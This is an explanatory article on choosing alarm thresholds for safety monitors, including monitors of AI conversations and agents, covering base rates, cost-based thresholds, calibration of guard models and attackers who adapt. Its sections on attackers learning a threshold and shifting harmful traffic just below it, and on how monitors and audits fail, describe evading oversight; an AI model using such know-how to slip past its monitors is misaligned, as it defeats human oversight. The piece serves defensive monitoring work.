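# How to set alarm thresholds for safety monitors when attackers adapt

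## What does a monitor's threshold decide, and where would it sit if nobody reacted to it?

A safety monitor reads messages, transactions or actions and scores how likely each one is to be harmful. Banks run monitors on card payments, mail providers run them on incoming email, and AI companies now run them on conversations with their models. The operator picks a threshold, and the monitor flags every item whose score reaches it. Some response follows the flag, such as a person reading the conversation or the company closing the account.

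Picking a threshold is hard because harmful items don't always score higher than harmless ones. *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) illustrates this with eye pressure, which tends to be higher in people with glaucoma. In the paper's made-up figures, normal eyes range from 0 to 40 and diseased eyes from 10 to 50, so a reading of 25 could come from either. No cutoff sorts all the readings between 10 and 40 correctly, and moving the cutoff only changes which mistakes the clinic makes.

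Two rates measure those mistakes. The detection rate, or true positive rate, is the share of harmful items that the monitor flags. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both. In a mammography example from Swets and colleagues, doctors who act when a woman's probability of cancer exceeds 5% find 80 of every 100 cancers and alarm 20 of every 100 healthy women. If they act at 2% instead, they find 95 of the cancers and alarm 50 of the healthy women.

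The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots a monitor's detection rate against its false positive rate as the threshold moves from strict to lenient. A more accurate monitor has a higher curve. Changing the threshold only moves the monitor to a different point on the same curve.

People often confuse a monitor's trade-off curve between false alarms and misses with the single point on it that a threshold picks, and this misleads them when they compare monitors. *Unknown Unknowns* (Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr, 2026) asked language models to judge, yes or no, whether another model's output was covertly manipulative, without telling them what kind of manipulation to look for. OpenAI's o3 wrongly flagged 3% of the clean outputs and missed 52% of the manipulative ones. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 wrongly flagged 66% and missed 2%. The paper describes these as opposite weaknesses, and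 in use they would be, but the two models may be almost equally good at telling manipulative outputs from clean ones. If each judge had an internal score that followed two bell curves of equal width, one for clean outputs and one for manipulative ones, the reported rates would put the centres of those curves about 1.8 standard deviations apart for o3 and about 1.6 apart for Opus 4. This is a rough estimate, because the rates are averages over ten kinds of manipulation. On that reading, most of the difference between the two models comes from their thresholds, which nobody deliberately set.

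### One day of traffic

Suppose a chat service carries 1,000,000 conversations a day and 100 of them are harmful. The base rate, the share of conversations that are harmful, is 1 in 10,000. A monitor gives each conversation one score. Scores are normally distributed for both harmless and harmful conversations, with a mean of 0 for harmless ones, a mean of 3 for harmful ones, and a standard deviation of 1 for each. These assumptions let us calculate what share of each group any threshold would flag. The last column of the table gives the precision, which is the share of flagged conversations that are harmful.

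| Threshold | False flags a day | Harmful conversations caught, of 100 | Detection rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.33 | about 10,000 | 75 | 75% | 0.7% |
| 3.09 | about 1,000 | 46 | 46% | 4.4% |
| 3.72 | about 100 | 24 | 24% | 19% |

Each step down the table cuts false flags by a factor of ten and the remaining catches by between a third and a half.

A gap of 3 standard deviations is generous by older standards. *Enhancing Aviation Security Through the Use of Signal Detection Theory* (Scurich, John and Burns, 2022) collected published values of this gap for tests such as polygraphs, cancer tests and weather forecasts. Commonly used tests separate their two groups by 1 to 2 standard deviations, and studies rarely report 3 or more. With a gap of 2 instead of 3, the threshold that gives 1,000 false flags a day would catch 14 harmful conversations rather than 46.

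Monitors for AI systems do better than that, at least on test sets. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) reports the area under the ROC curve, which equals the chance that a randomly chosen harmful item scores above a randomly chosen harmless one. The paper's monitors of AI agents' actions reached 0.95 on attacks that split a harmful goal into innocent-looking requests, and 0.99 on attacks that plant instructions in material the agent reads. The imagined chat monitor's area of 0.98 falls between the two.

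Assuming one score per conversation is a simplification. In the benchmark of Pramod and colleagues, a monitor scores an agent's run repeatedly as it proceeds, and the first score to reach the threshold raises the flag. A lower threshold therefore tends to raise the flag sooner as well as more often. The flag can come too soon, because they give credit only if the first flag falls between the agent's first commitment to something harmful and when it carries out the attacker's goal. For the planted-instruction attacks, the median window is two messages long.

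### Why most flags are false

At a threshold of 3.09, the monitor has a false positive rate of only 0.1%, but about 95 of every 100 flags are still false. Harmless conversations outnumber harmful ones by 9,999 to 1, so even 0.1% of them is about ten times the number of harmful conversations. A conversation that scores exactly 3, the average for harmful conversations, has less than a 1% chance of being harmful.

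Most people underestimate how many alarms will be false when attacks are rare. Axelsson (2000) brought this point to computer security in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, starting with a medical test that is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people. If 1 person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has about a 1% chance of being ill. Axelsson then imagined a small computer installation that produces 1,000,000 log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each leaving traces in about ten records. With a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, two thirds of the alarms would be real if the detector flagged every intrusion record, and 58% if it flagged 70% of them. With a false alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of the alarms would be real even if it flagged every intrusion record.

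Reducing the detection rate from 100% to 70% barely changed how informative an alarm was, but a hundredfold increase in the false alarm rate made alarms nearly useless. Axelsson concluded that a detector is limited by its ability to suppress false alarms. In published tests, several systems had false alarm rates ten to a thousand times higher than his requirement allowed.

The same arithmetic now applies to language models that judge other models' conversations. Srivastav and colleagues write it as a formula, where π is the base rate:

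precision = (detection rate × π) / (detection rate × π + false positive rate × (1 − π))

When told which kind of manipulation to look for, GPT-4.1 caught 88% of manipulative outputs and wrongly flagged 10% of clean ones. On the test set, where half the outputs are manipulative, those rates give a precision of about 90%. If only 1 in 10,000 outputs were manipulative, the same rates would give a precision below 0.1%.

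Some judges raise false alarms much more often. *AICompanionBench* (2026) tested language models that screen conversations between people and AI companions. The share of harmless conversations they marked as harmful ranged from 3% for a small Qwen model to 90% for Mistral Medium 3. Even the 3% rate would produce 30,000 false flags a day on the imagined chat service.

Part of the problem is how researchers build tests. Pramod and colleagues note that misuse is rare in the world "but not in a benchmark designed to study it", so they avoid any measure that shifts with the proportion of harmful examples. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), which tests whether models can predict another model's unethical actions before they happen, instead recomputes precision for a base rate of 8%. None of the models it tested caught at least 75% of the bad cases while keeping precision at 70% or above. Even 8% is high for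 a mass-market service. A monitor that caught exactly 75% with 70% precision at that base rate would flag about 2.8% of harmless items. If 1 item in 10,000 were harmful, about 0.3% of the items it flagged would be harmful.

Accuracy, the share of all items that a monitor gets right, doesn't help either, because a monitor that never flags anything gets 99.99% of the conversations on the chat service right.

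Low precision doesn't by itself make a threshold bad. At 2.33, fewer than 1 flag in 100 is real, but the flags catch three quarters of the harmful conversations, and harmful conversations are more than 70 times as common among those flagged as in the traffic overall. Raising precision to 50% would require a threshold of about 4.25, at which the monitor catches 11 harmful conversations a day and misses 89. Whether 10,000 false flags is too many depends on how bad a false flag is compared with a miss, which the ROC curve doesn't show.

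### The threshold that costs least

Write C_FP for the cost of flagging a harmless item (over and above letting it pass) and C_FN for the cost of missing a harmful one (over and above catching it). Take an item whose probability of being harmful is p. Flagging it costs (1 − p) × C_FP on average, because the flag is a mistake with probability 1 − p. Letting it pass costs p × C_FN on average. Flagging is the cheaper choice when

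p × C_FN > (1 − p) × C_FP, which rearranges to p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

Elkan (2001) derives this rule in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*. Under the rule, it can be right to act as if an item were harmful when it is probably harmless, which some people find odd. His example is a bank declining a large card payment that is most likely legitimate.

If a miss is 1,000 times as costly as a false flag, the rule is to flag anything with more than a 1 in 1,001 chance of being harmful, or roughly 0.1%. To use the rule on raw scores, someone has to turn that probability into a score, and the ROC curve shows how. With base rate π, the average cost per item is

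π × (1 − detection rate) × C_FN + (1 − π) × false positive rate × C_FP.

Provost and Fawcett (2001), in *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*, point out that all the combinations of detection and false positive rate with the same cost lie on a straight line, and that every such line has the slope

(1 − π) × C_FP / (π × C_FN).

The best threshold is where the ROC curve touches the highest of these lines, so the curve and the line have the same slope there. Lowering the threshold helps until it reaches this point, beyond which the harm from extra false alarms outweighs the benefit of extra detections. Swets and colleagues credit the formula to Peterson, Birdsall and Fox, who derived it for signal detection in 1954.

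The slope of the ROC curve at a given threshold is also the likelihood ratio at that score, which is the height of the harmful bell curve divided by the height of the harmless one. For the chat service, the likelihood ratio at a score s is exp(3s − 4.5). The slope that minimises cost is 9,999/1,000, or almost exactly 10. Setting the two equal gives s = 2.27. At that threshold, the monitor raises about 11,700 false flags a day and catches 77 of the 100 harmful conversations. The two versions of the rule agree, because multiplying a likelihood ratio of 10 by prior odds of 1 to 9,999 gives odds of about 1 to 1,000 that a conversation with that score is harmful.

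Hitting 2.27 exactly matters very little. If a false flag counts as 1 unit of loss and a miss as 1,000, the daily loss is about 34,900 at 2.27 and 35,000 at 2.33, but about 54,600 at 3.09. It would be 100,000 if the monitor never flagged anything.

Misjudging how much worse a miss is than a false flag matters a good deal more. A tenfold change in that ratio moves the best threshold by about 0.77. If a miss is only 100 times as bad as a false flag, the best threshold is 3.03, which produces about 1,200 false flags a day. If it is 10,000 times as bad, the best threshold is 1.5, which produces about 66,800. A tenfold error in the base rate moves the threshold by nearly as much. Provost and Fawcett argue that people seldom know either quantity precisely and that both drift. In fraud detection, for example, the amount of fraud changes from month to month and the costs change with staffing.

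The harm from a false alarm also depends on the response it triggers, not on the monitor. Locking an innocent customer out of an account does more harm than taking thirty seconds of a reviewer's time, so one monitor can reasonably have a low threshold for sending a case to review and a high one for locking the account. In a medical example from Swets and colleagues, a false positive mammogram did less harm once a less invasive needle biopsy came into use, and they suggest that radiologists' thresholds may have become more lenient as a result.

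Elkan also warns that people who fill in a table of costs often measure the entries from different baselines. His example is a well-known data set on bank loans, whose cost table treats a lost profit in one cell as money paid out but leaves out the matching gain. The equivalent mistake for a safety monitor would be to attribute all of an attack's damage to a miss when a flag would have prevented only half of it.

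### Caps and budgets

Many operators won't say how many wasted reviews would be as bad as one miss. Their reluctance is understandable, because a miss could be a conversation in which a model helps someone hurt people. Two other rules seem to avoid this comparison.

The Neyman-Pearson rule caps the false positive rate and maximizes the detection rate under that cap. Neyman and Pearson (1933) proved in *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* that, among all tests with the same false positive rate, one that flags the items with the highest likelihood ratios detects the most. On the chat service, the likelihood ratio rises steadily with the score, so the best test under a cap is a threshold on the score. With a cap of 1%, the threshold is 2.33.

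Researchers who study monitors for language models often cap the false positive rate, which limits false alarms but doesn't guarantee any level of detection. Pramod and colleagues, for example, report detection at a false positive rate below 10%. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) compares several monitors that read a model's output as it appears and raise an alarm partway through. All of them kept false alarms under control, but their ability to detect harm varied strongly with whether the underlying classifier had been trained for that job.

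A cap that suits a benchmark may also be far too loose for a live service. With a 10% cap, the imagined monitor would catch 96 of the 100 harmful conversations but raise 100,000 false flags a day.

A review budget sets the threshold by how many flagged items people can read. If reviewers can handle K cases a day, the monitor passes them the day's K highest-scoring items, and the threshold is the K-th highest score. Provost and Fawcett call this "workforce utilization" and note that it resembles the Neyman-Pearson rule, but with a fixed number of cases instead of a fixed percentage. It is probably the most natural rule for an organisation with a review team of a given size. On the chat service, a team that can read about 1,000 conversations a day has a threshold of about 3.09.

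Both rules still imply how bad a miss is relative to a false flag. Each one picks a point on the ROC curve, and we can solve the slope formula for the ratio implied by the slope at that point. At a threshold of 3.09, the slope, which equals the likelihood ratio, is about 118. Dividing 9,999 by 118 gives about 85, so the team with room for 1,000 flags sets the same threshold as a team that had decided a miss is 85 times as bad as a false flag. Perhaps nobody in the organisation has stated that ratio or would agree with it.

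| Rule | Threshold | False flags a day | Caught, of 100 | Implied cost of a miss, in false flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap false positives at 10% | 1.28 | 100,000 | 96 | about 19,000 |
| Minimise cost, with a miss at 1,000 | 2.27 | 11,700 | 77 | 1,000 |
| Cap false positives at 1% | 2.33 | 10,000 | 75 | about 830 |
| Review about 1,000 flags | 3.09 | 1,000 | 46 | about 85 |
| Review about 120 flags | 3.72 | 100 | 24 | about 13 |

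Scurich and colleagues make a similar complaint about airport security, where officials' procedures carry implicit assumptions about which errors are tolerable. Those assumptions, they argue, may neither maximise safety nor be acceptable to everyone affected. Yet a default in their own primer shows how easily this happens. In a worked example they choose the cutoff with the largest sum of the detection rate and the share of harmless cases that pass. That looks neutral. On the chat service it would put the threshold at 1.5, halfway between the two means, and so treat one miss as being as bad as 9,999 false flags. (They do give the full formula, with costs and base rates, later in the same work.)

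The implied ratio doesn't change today's threshold, because the team has a fixed number of reviewers, but it does help decide how big the team should be. Suppose the managers of the chat service believe a miss is as bad as 1,000 false flags. With the threshold at 3.09, the next conversation just below it has a better than 1% chance of being harmful, so reading it is worth more than ten times the reviewer time it takes, and the managers should hire more reviewers.

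The three rules also give different thresholds when the traffic changes. Suppose the number of harmful conversations rises from 100 a day to 1,000, with the same spread of scores as before. A team that minimises the total loss from errors, and counts a miss as equal to 85 false flags, should lower its threshold from 3.09 to about 2.3, because a conversation with any given score is now far more likely to be harmful. A cap on the false positive rate leaves the threshold unchanged. A fixed budget of about 1,000 flags raises it from about 3.1 to about 3.2, because more harmful conversations score high enough to be flagged but the number of flags can't grow. Detection then falls from 46% to 41%, and the threshold implies that a miss is equal to fewer than 6 false flags, down from about 85. To prevent this fall in detection, an organisation with a fixed budget needs a way to notice surges and add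 reviewers.

### When the scores can move

All of these calculations assume that the harmful scores don't change with the threshold. Their mean is 3 whether the threshold is 2.27 or 3.72. That assumption is safe for glaucoma, since publishing a clinic's cutoff doesn't lower anyone's eye pressure. It is much less safe when the harmful items come from people who don't want to be caught.

An adaptive attacker changes their attack based on what they know or learn about the monitor. They may learn some of this from probes, which are attempts made to find out how the monitor responds. Lisý, Kessl and Pevný (2014), in *Randomized Operating Point Selection in Adversarial Classification*, use the example of someone guessing passwords on a server. The defender decides how many login attempts per second justify a closer look, and the attacker chooses the score by deciding how many to make. Lisý and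 colleagues argue that the usual cost-minimising point on the ROC curve is best only if no such attacker is present.

Game theory offers two ideas for working out what happens when attackers adapt. In an equilibrium, neither side would gain by changing its strategy while the other side's stays the same. Under commitment, the defender fixes a rule first and keeps to it while the attacker responds, which economists call the Stackelberg setting. *Optimal Thresholds for Intrusion Detection Systems* (Laszka, Abbas and colleagues, 2016) models a defender who commits to thresholds on several computer systems, expecting an attacker who can work out those thresholds and will then choose the targets that benefit the attacker most.

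The cost rule doesn't account for that response. It uses a base rate, two costs and an ROC curve, and it treats the curve as a fixed property of the monitor. The Neyman-Pearson cap and the review budget also treat the curve as fixed. All three assume that the harmful items would get the same scores at any threshold.

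## Can the score be read as a probability once attackers adapt?

The cost rule sets a cutoff on probability, which is about 0.1% when a miss counts as 1,000 false flags. Many monitors already report a score between 0 and 1 that looks like a probability. Comparing that score directly with the cutoff, without using the ROC curve, works only if the score really is a probability for the traffic the monitor is screening today.

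A monitor is calibrated if about 10% of the items it scores at 10% are harmful, and likewise for every other score. A reliability table checks this by grouping items into score bands and listing the share of harmful items in each band. The table below covers one day on the imagined chat service. Its last column shows the probabilities a monitor would give if its developers had fitted them to a test set in which half the conversations are harmful.

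| Score | Conversations a day | Harmful | Share harmful | Reported after fitting to a half-harmful test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2 | about 977,200 | 16 | 0.002% | below 82% |
| 2 to 2.99 | about 21,400 | 34 | 0.16% | 82% to 98.9% |
| 2.99 to 3.09 | 398 | 4 | 1.0% | about 99% |
| 3.09 to 3.8 | 954 | 25 | 2.6% | 99.2% to 99.9% |
| 3.8 and above | 94 | 21 | 23% | above 99.9% |

A calibrated monitor's average probability in each band would match the share in the fourth column. The monitor in the last column is calibrated on its test set, but its probabilities are badly wrong on the service.

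Researchers usually summarise such tables with one of two numbers. Write p for the probability reported for an item and y for the truth, which is 1 if the item is harmful and 0 if it isn't. The Brier score is the average squared error over N items:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − y)²

The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between the reported and the actual share, weighted by the number of items n in each band:

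ECE = Σ (n/N) × |share harmful in the band − average p in the band|

Many papers use a variant that compares a model's confidence in whichever label it chose with how often that label was right.

When harm is rare, a useless monitor can score very well on both measures. If 0.01% of conversations on the chat service were harmful, a monitor that gave every conversation a 0.01% probability of harm would have an ECE of zero and a Brier score of 0.0001, but it couldn't tell harmful conversations from harmless ones.

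### Fixing the numbers without changing the ranking

Recalibration uses a function fitted to labelled examples to replace each score with a better probability. If the function is strictly increasing, the items stay in the same order. Every threshold on the old scores then has a matching threshold on the new ones that flags the same items, so the ROC curve doesn't change. A common method is temperature scaling, which *UniGuard* (2026) describes as dividing a model's raw outputs by a single number learned from held-out examples. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) reports that temperature scaling cut one monitor's expected calibration error (ECE) from 4.3% to 1.5%. It also reports that 99.8% of the scores from a monitor that reasons before it answers were zero or one. Recalibration can't help much there, because no function of the score can separate items that have the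 same score.

Fitting a different function to each kind of input can change the ranking. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) fits a separate function to each cluster of inputs because its detector's scores are on a different scale in each one.

An operator who reviews the 1,000 highest-scoring conversations each day doesn't need calibrated scores, because only their order matters. Calibration is necessary when several monitors feed one review queue, since cases from different monitors have to be compared. It's also necessary when the operator sets a threshold by weighing the harm of a missed attack against that of a false alarm. If the operator applied the 0.1% rule to the probabilities in the table's last column, the monitor would flag about 789,000 harmless conversations a day.

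That particular error is easy to correct, because it comes entirely from the base rate. With π again as the base rate, multiply the odds:

new odds = old odds × [π_new / (1 − π_new)] ÷ [π_old / (1 − π_old)]

A reported 99% means odds of 99 to 1 that a conversation is harmful, if harmful and harmless conversations are equally common, as they were in the test set. On the service, only 1 conversation in 10,000 is harmful, so we multiply those odds by 1/9,999. This gives odds of 99 to 9,999, a probability of just under 1%, which agrees with the table.

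The correction for the base rate is simple for some monitors. Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, built one that scores how well a text fits the label "unsafe" and how well it fits "safe". The first score minus the second is an estimate of the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, which they convert to a probability by assuming that the two labels are equally common. An operator with a base rate of 1 in 10,000 would subtract 9.2, the natural logarithm of 9,999, from this estimate before converting it.

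The correction needs a good estimate of the new base rate, and it assumes that harmful items look the same as before and only their number has changed. *Just Ask Jev* (Guo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difficulty. It tests Jev, a commercial model trained to return calibrated probabilities, on 44 benchmarks of failures such as deception and prompt injection. Jev's expected calibration error (ECE) was only 0.047 across the pooled benchmarks, but the median for individual benchmarks was 0.168, compared with about 0.074 expected by chance from a perfectly calibrated model. Jev still ranked items well, but its average probability typically missed a benchmark's share of failures by 12.5 percentage points. A standard method for inferring the base rate from unlabeled scores made its yes-or-no decisions worse.

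### How well calibrated are current monitors?

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, tested nine guard models, which are language models trained to label messages as safe or unsafe. The lowest average expected calibration error (ECE, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy) was 14.4% for users' prompts and 11.4% for models' responses. Several guard models gave most of their answers with more than 90% confidence. ECE also varied widely between tests. Llama-Guard's was 9% on one set of prompts and 68% on another. On prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards, WildGuard classified very well, with an F1 score (which combines precision and detection rate) of 92.8%, but its ECE was 34.9%.

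Newer monitors are somewhat better. Lek and colleagues report an average ECE of 8.75% for their own model and 13.84% for Qwen3Guard, although Qwen3Guard ranks items slightly better. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) describes a training method that reduced the error of the Llama Guard models by 35–40%. *ProbGuard* (2026) estimates risk from the probabilities a language model gives to its possible next words, and it beat guard models on both ECE and Brier score on nearly every dataset. But the probabilities can still be unreliable on unfamiliar data. *CorrectGuard* (2026) trained models to estimate whether a guard model's verdict was right. On datasets unlike the training data, the best model had an ECE of 20.6%, even though all the models ranked verdicts well. Ranking seems to degrade much less than calibration when the data change.

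Language models asked to state a number also use very few of the numbers available. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models to answer questions and rate their confidence from 0 to 100. Each model's three most common ratings accounted for at least 78% of its answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 68% of its answers a rating of 100, and 79% of those were right. Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026), in *The Format is the Filter*, found a similar pattern in models that grade training data. Between 75% and nearly 100% of scores were multiples of five, and the 0–100 scale was equivalent to only 7 to 12 equally used levels. Neither study tested safety monitors, but Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, used language models to score possible cyberattacks in whole numbers and found that so many items tied that lowering the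 threshold by one step could overshoot the intended false positive rate. Even if a model used every whole number, the scale would be too coarse for rare harms, because the chat service needs a threshold of 0.1%, which falls between 0% and 1%.

A low ECE is also weak evidence that a monitor scores attacks accurately. In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) tested Meta's Prompt-Guard-2 on 838 documents, 60 of which contained planted harmful instructions. The ECE was 0.062 over all the documents and 0.907 over the attacks alone. Biswas proves that m attacks that a monitor confidently scores as safe can add at most m/N to the ECE over N items. On the chat service, even if the monitor confidently scored all 100 harmful conversations as safe, they could add at most 0.0001 to the ECE.

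The error on attacks alone, however, can be high even for a perfectly calibrated monitor. It compares each attack's score with 1, and when attacks are rare, such a monitor gives most of them low probabilities. On the chat service, its error would be about 0.91. The detector's error of 0.907 therefore shows that it gives attacks low scores, which matters a great deal, but doesn't by itself show that it is badly calibrated.

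### Gathering just below the threshold

Suppose the chat service has a perfectly calibrated monitor and flags conversations that score 3.09 or higher. The band just below, from 2.99 to 3.09, holds 394 harmless and 4 harmful conversations, so 1% are harmful. The 46 attackers whom the monitor would have caught learn where the threshold is and change their conversations just enough to land in that band. The band then holds 394 harmless and 50 harmful conversations, so 11% are harmful. About 1,000 harmless conversations and no harmful ones remain above the threshold, so precision falls from 4.4% to zero.

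The monitor has not changed. It still gives conversations in the band a score of about 1% and some conversations above the threshold a score of more than 10%, although no harmful conversations remain above the threshold.

The example is extreme because it assumes that every attacker knows the threshold, can control the score precisely and loses nothing by the change. People do behave this way around some limits, such as by keeping cash deposits just under the amount a bank must report. If only some attackers adapted, the probabilities would be wrong in the same direction but by less.

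Neither of the earlier corrections helps. The base rate is still 1 in 10,000, so the odds correction multiplies the odds by 1 and leaves the scores unchanged. An increasing function can't repair the scores because it keeps them in the same order, and the share of harmful conversations is now 11% in the band and zero above it. The attackers have changed the ranking, and with it the ROC curve. A routine check would probably miss the change, since the ECE over the whole service rises from zero to less than 0.0001.

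Calibration depends on both the monitor and the population it is used on. The monitor computes a score from the text, but how often texts like it are harmful depends on who is writing them. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo et al., 2020) studies the general problem that when people respond to a prediction, using it changes the population it was supposed to describe.

### Relabelling and random audits

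The obvious remedy is to refit the probabilities often on newly labeled conversations, but these need to include some that scored below the threshold. If reviewers label only flagged conversations, every label comes back "harmless" after the attackers move, and the attacks seem to have stopped. Labels from below the threshold would reveal the band where 11% of conversations are harmful, and the operator could then lower the threshold to 2.99. That would catch all 50 attackers in the band until they moved again.

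Frequent relabelling thus assumes either that labels arrive faster than attackers adapt or that the back-and-forth eventually settles. Perdomo and colleagues give conditions under which repeated retraining settles on the best rule for the population it produces. But *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (2021) shows that such stable rules may no longer exist once a randomly chosen share of the population doesn't adapt. This is a problem for a chat service, where nearly all users are harmless and most have no reason to think about the monitor. In the example, no threshold that catches anyone is stable, because attackers lose nothing by moving.

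Random audits supply the missing labels. The operator has people read randomly chosen unflagged conversations, and an attacker can't avoid this by choosing a particular score. But harm is so rare that audits reveal changes slowly. Suppose the team doubles its work by reading 1,000 of these conversations a day. It would find about one harmful conversation every 19 days before the attackers adapt, and about one every ten days after all 100 harmful conversations have ended up below the threshold. It could take months to notice the difference. Reviewers also make mistakes. If they wrongly judged 1 in 1,000 harmless conversations to be harmful, they would report ten false discoveries for every real one.

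Sampling just below the threshold is far more efficient. If the team read 100 random conversations a day from the band between 2.99 and 3.09, it would normally find one harmful conversation, and after the move it would find about 11. The change would be obvious within a day or two. The operator can still estimate the total number of harmful conversations by weighting each one found. If the team reads 100 of the 444 conversations in the band, each harmful one counts as 4.44.

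This version assumes that attackers stop close to the threshold. If they could lower their scores to between 0 and 1, they would hide among 341,000 harmless conversations. A sensible audit would probably put most of its effort just below the threshold and spread the rest thinly over all the other scores.

### Guarantees that don't rely on a fixed population

Online calibration aims to produce calibrated probabilities for any sequence of outcomes, even one chosen by an opponent. *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond T^(2/3)* (2026) describes a game in which, each round, a forecaster picks a probability while an adversary who knows the whole history picks the outcome, and then each sees the other's choice. Foster and Vohra proved in 1998 that a forecaster who randomises can keep the expected total calibration error after T rounds to the order of T^(2/3), so the average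 error per round shrinks like 1/T^(1/3).

Gupta and Ramdas (2022) note in *Faster online calibration without randomization* that the standard guarantee fails if the forecaster doesn't randomise or if the adversary sees the random draw. An adversary who knows the forecast in advance can make the item harmless whenever the forecast is above one half and harmful whenever it is below. Weaker definitions of calibration are easier to satisfy. For one of them, *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration* (2026) cites a method without randomness whose total error over T forecasts never exceeds 2√T + 1.

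These results assume that the forecaster learns every outcome. An operator learns the truth only about conversations that somebody reads, and the attackers in the example are in conversations that nobody reads. The guarantee is also loose when harm is rare. After a day of 1,000,000 fully labelled conversations, the bound of 1/T^(1/3) is 1%, ignoring constants, which is 100 times the base rate. A forecaster that reported zero for everything would do better, with an error of 0.01%. *Optimal Recalibration of an Online Predictor* (2026) recalibrates an existing predictor to within ε while losing little accuracy. This takes on the order of 1/ε³ rounds, and the paper proves that no method can do it in fewer. For an error of 0.1%, that is about a billion labelled conversations, or nearly three years of traffic.

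Conformal methods are designed to limit an error rate instead. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* uses labelled examples to pick the most sensitive threshold that keeps the false positive rate under a cap, with a small allowance for sample size. Because of this allowance, a cap of 0.1% requires at least 999 harmless examples. The method assumes the examples and future traffic are exchangeable, which roughly means they come from the same source and their order carries no information.

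Adaptive attackers break this assumption for harmful conversations but not for harmless ones. In the example, the false positive rate is still 0.1% after the attackers move. An operator can therefore keep relying on a cap on false positives, at least until the harmless traffic changes, which *Beyond AUROC* (2026) warns may happen. A promised detection rate is much less reliable, because it was measured on attacks from before the attackers adapted.

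Some researchers have tried to account for the population's reaction in the guarantee. *Performative Risk Control* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) recalibrates in rounds and keeps the chosen risk under its limit throughout, while the population responds. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (Mahrous and Di Pietro, 2026) works out how strong a reaction such methods can withstand. L is the most that the population can change per unit of change in the predictor. When L is below 1, a guarantee is possible but takes about 1/(1 − L)² times as much data, which is 4 times as much at L = 0.5 and 100 times as much at L = 0.9. When L is 1 or more, no method can guarantee a given accuracy for every such population unless it is allowed to answer "harmful or harmless", which is always correct but gives the operator no information.

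L is large when people can easily change their behaviour, as in the example, where lowering the threshold by 0.1 would make half the attackers change theirs. Their reaction looks tiny when measured over all traffic, because they account for only 1 conversation in 10,000. But the guarantee then applies only to the traffic as a whole, and a monitor could be right about 99% of conversations while missing every attack.

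## Should a monitor report a score, a few grades, or a yes or no?

A monitor computes a score for every conversation. The operator can give the reviewers and software that act on the result that score, a grade such as low, medium or high, or a yes or no. Either of the last two settles part of the decision before anyone reads the result. What outsiders should see is a separate question, because attackers can use a visible score to adjust their attacks.

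### A perfect reader never loses by seeing more

In the early 1950s the statistician David Blackwell proved a theorem about when one source of information is better than another. The second source is a "garbling" of the first if someone could imitate it by relabelling the first source's results or adding noise to them, without knowing anything more about the truth. A yes or no is a garbling of a score, since anyone with the score and the threshold can work out the yes or no.

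*The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists three conditions that Blackwell showed to be equivalent for two sources of information, A and B: (1) B is a garbling of A; (2) any strategy a decision-maker could carry out with B is also possible with A; and (3) everyone who reasons by Bayes' rule does at least as well with A as with B, whatever they believed beforehand and however they weigh the possible outcomes. A yes or no derived from a score is a garbling of that score, so an ideal reader never does worse with the score. Whoever designs the report doesn't need to know how that reader weighs the outcomes.

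Real readers can do worse with a score than with a yes or no, because they can misuse the extra information. Suppose reviewers on the chat service have to read every flagged conversation, and the monitor flags anything with at least a 0.1% chance of being harmful. They read about 11,700 conversations a day and catch 77 of the 100 harmful ones. If their screens showed the probability instead, and they skipped anything below 5% because it looked negligible, they would catch 28.

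*Designing Experiments for External Decision Makers* (2026) describes the general problem. If a reader's rule isn't the best one at every level of belief, more informative data can push the reader towards beliefs where the rule goes wrong. *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules* (2023) proves that, among rules that systematically distort beliefs, only Bayes' rule guarantees that better information never hurts and sometimes helps. But it also cites work showing that, under a broad range of imperfect rules, some information is never worse than none.

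### Deriving the grades from the responses

A reader who chooses among only a few responses may need only a few grades. Suppose missing a harmful conversation causes a loss of 1,000 units, wrongly blocking a harmless one causes a loss of 10, and a review causes a loss of 1 and always settles the case correctly. The average loss from each response then depends on p, the probability that the conversation is harmful.

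| Response | Cost if harmless | Cost if harmful | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let it pass | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000p |
| Review it | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Block it | 10 | 0 | 10(1 − p) |

Letting the conversation pass has the lowest expected loss when 1,000p is below 1, which means a probability below 0.1%. Blocking has the lowest expected loss when 10(1 − p) is below 1, which means a probability above 90%. Anything in between should go to review. Three grades with cuts at 0.1% and 90% are therefore enough for a reader with no other evidence to choose the right response. A fourth grade would be useful only if it led to a fourth response, such as a quick look instead of a full investigation.

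Without reviewers, the single cut is where 1,000p = 10(1 − p), just under 1%. This differs from both of the old cuts, so an operator can't get a good yes or no by merging the middle grade into one of its neighbours.

On the chat service, probabilities of 0.1%, 1% and 90% correspond to scores of about 2.27, 3.03 and 5.30. The next table shows the daily loss under several arrangements, assuming the reader uses the verdict as well as possible.

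| Responses available | Verdict | Harmful conversations stopped, of 100 | Daily loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass, review or block | Score, or three grades | 77 | about 34,900 |
| Pass or review | Yes or no, cut at 0.1% | 77 | about 34,900 |
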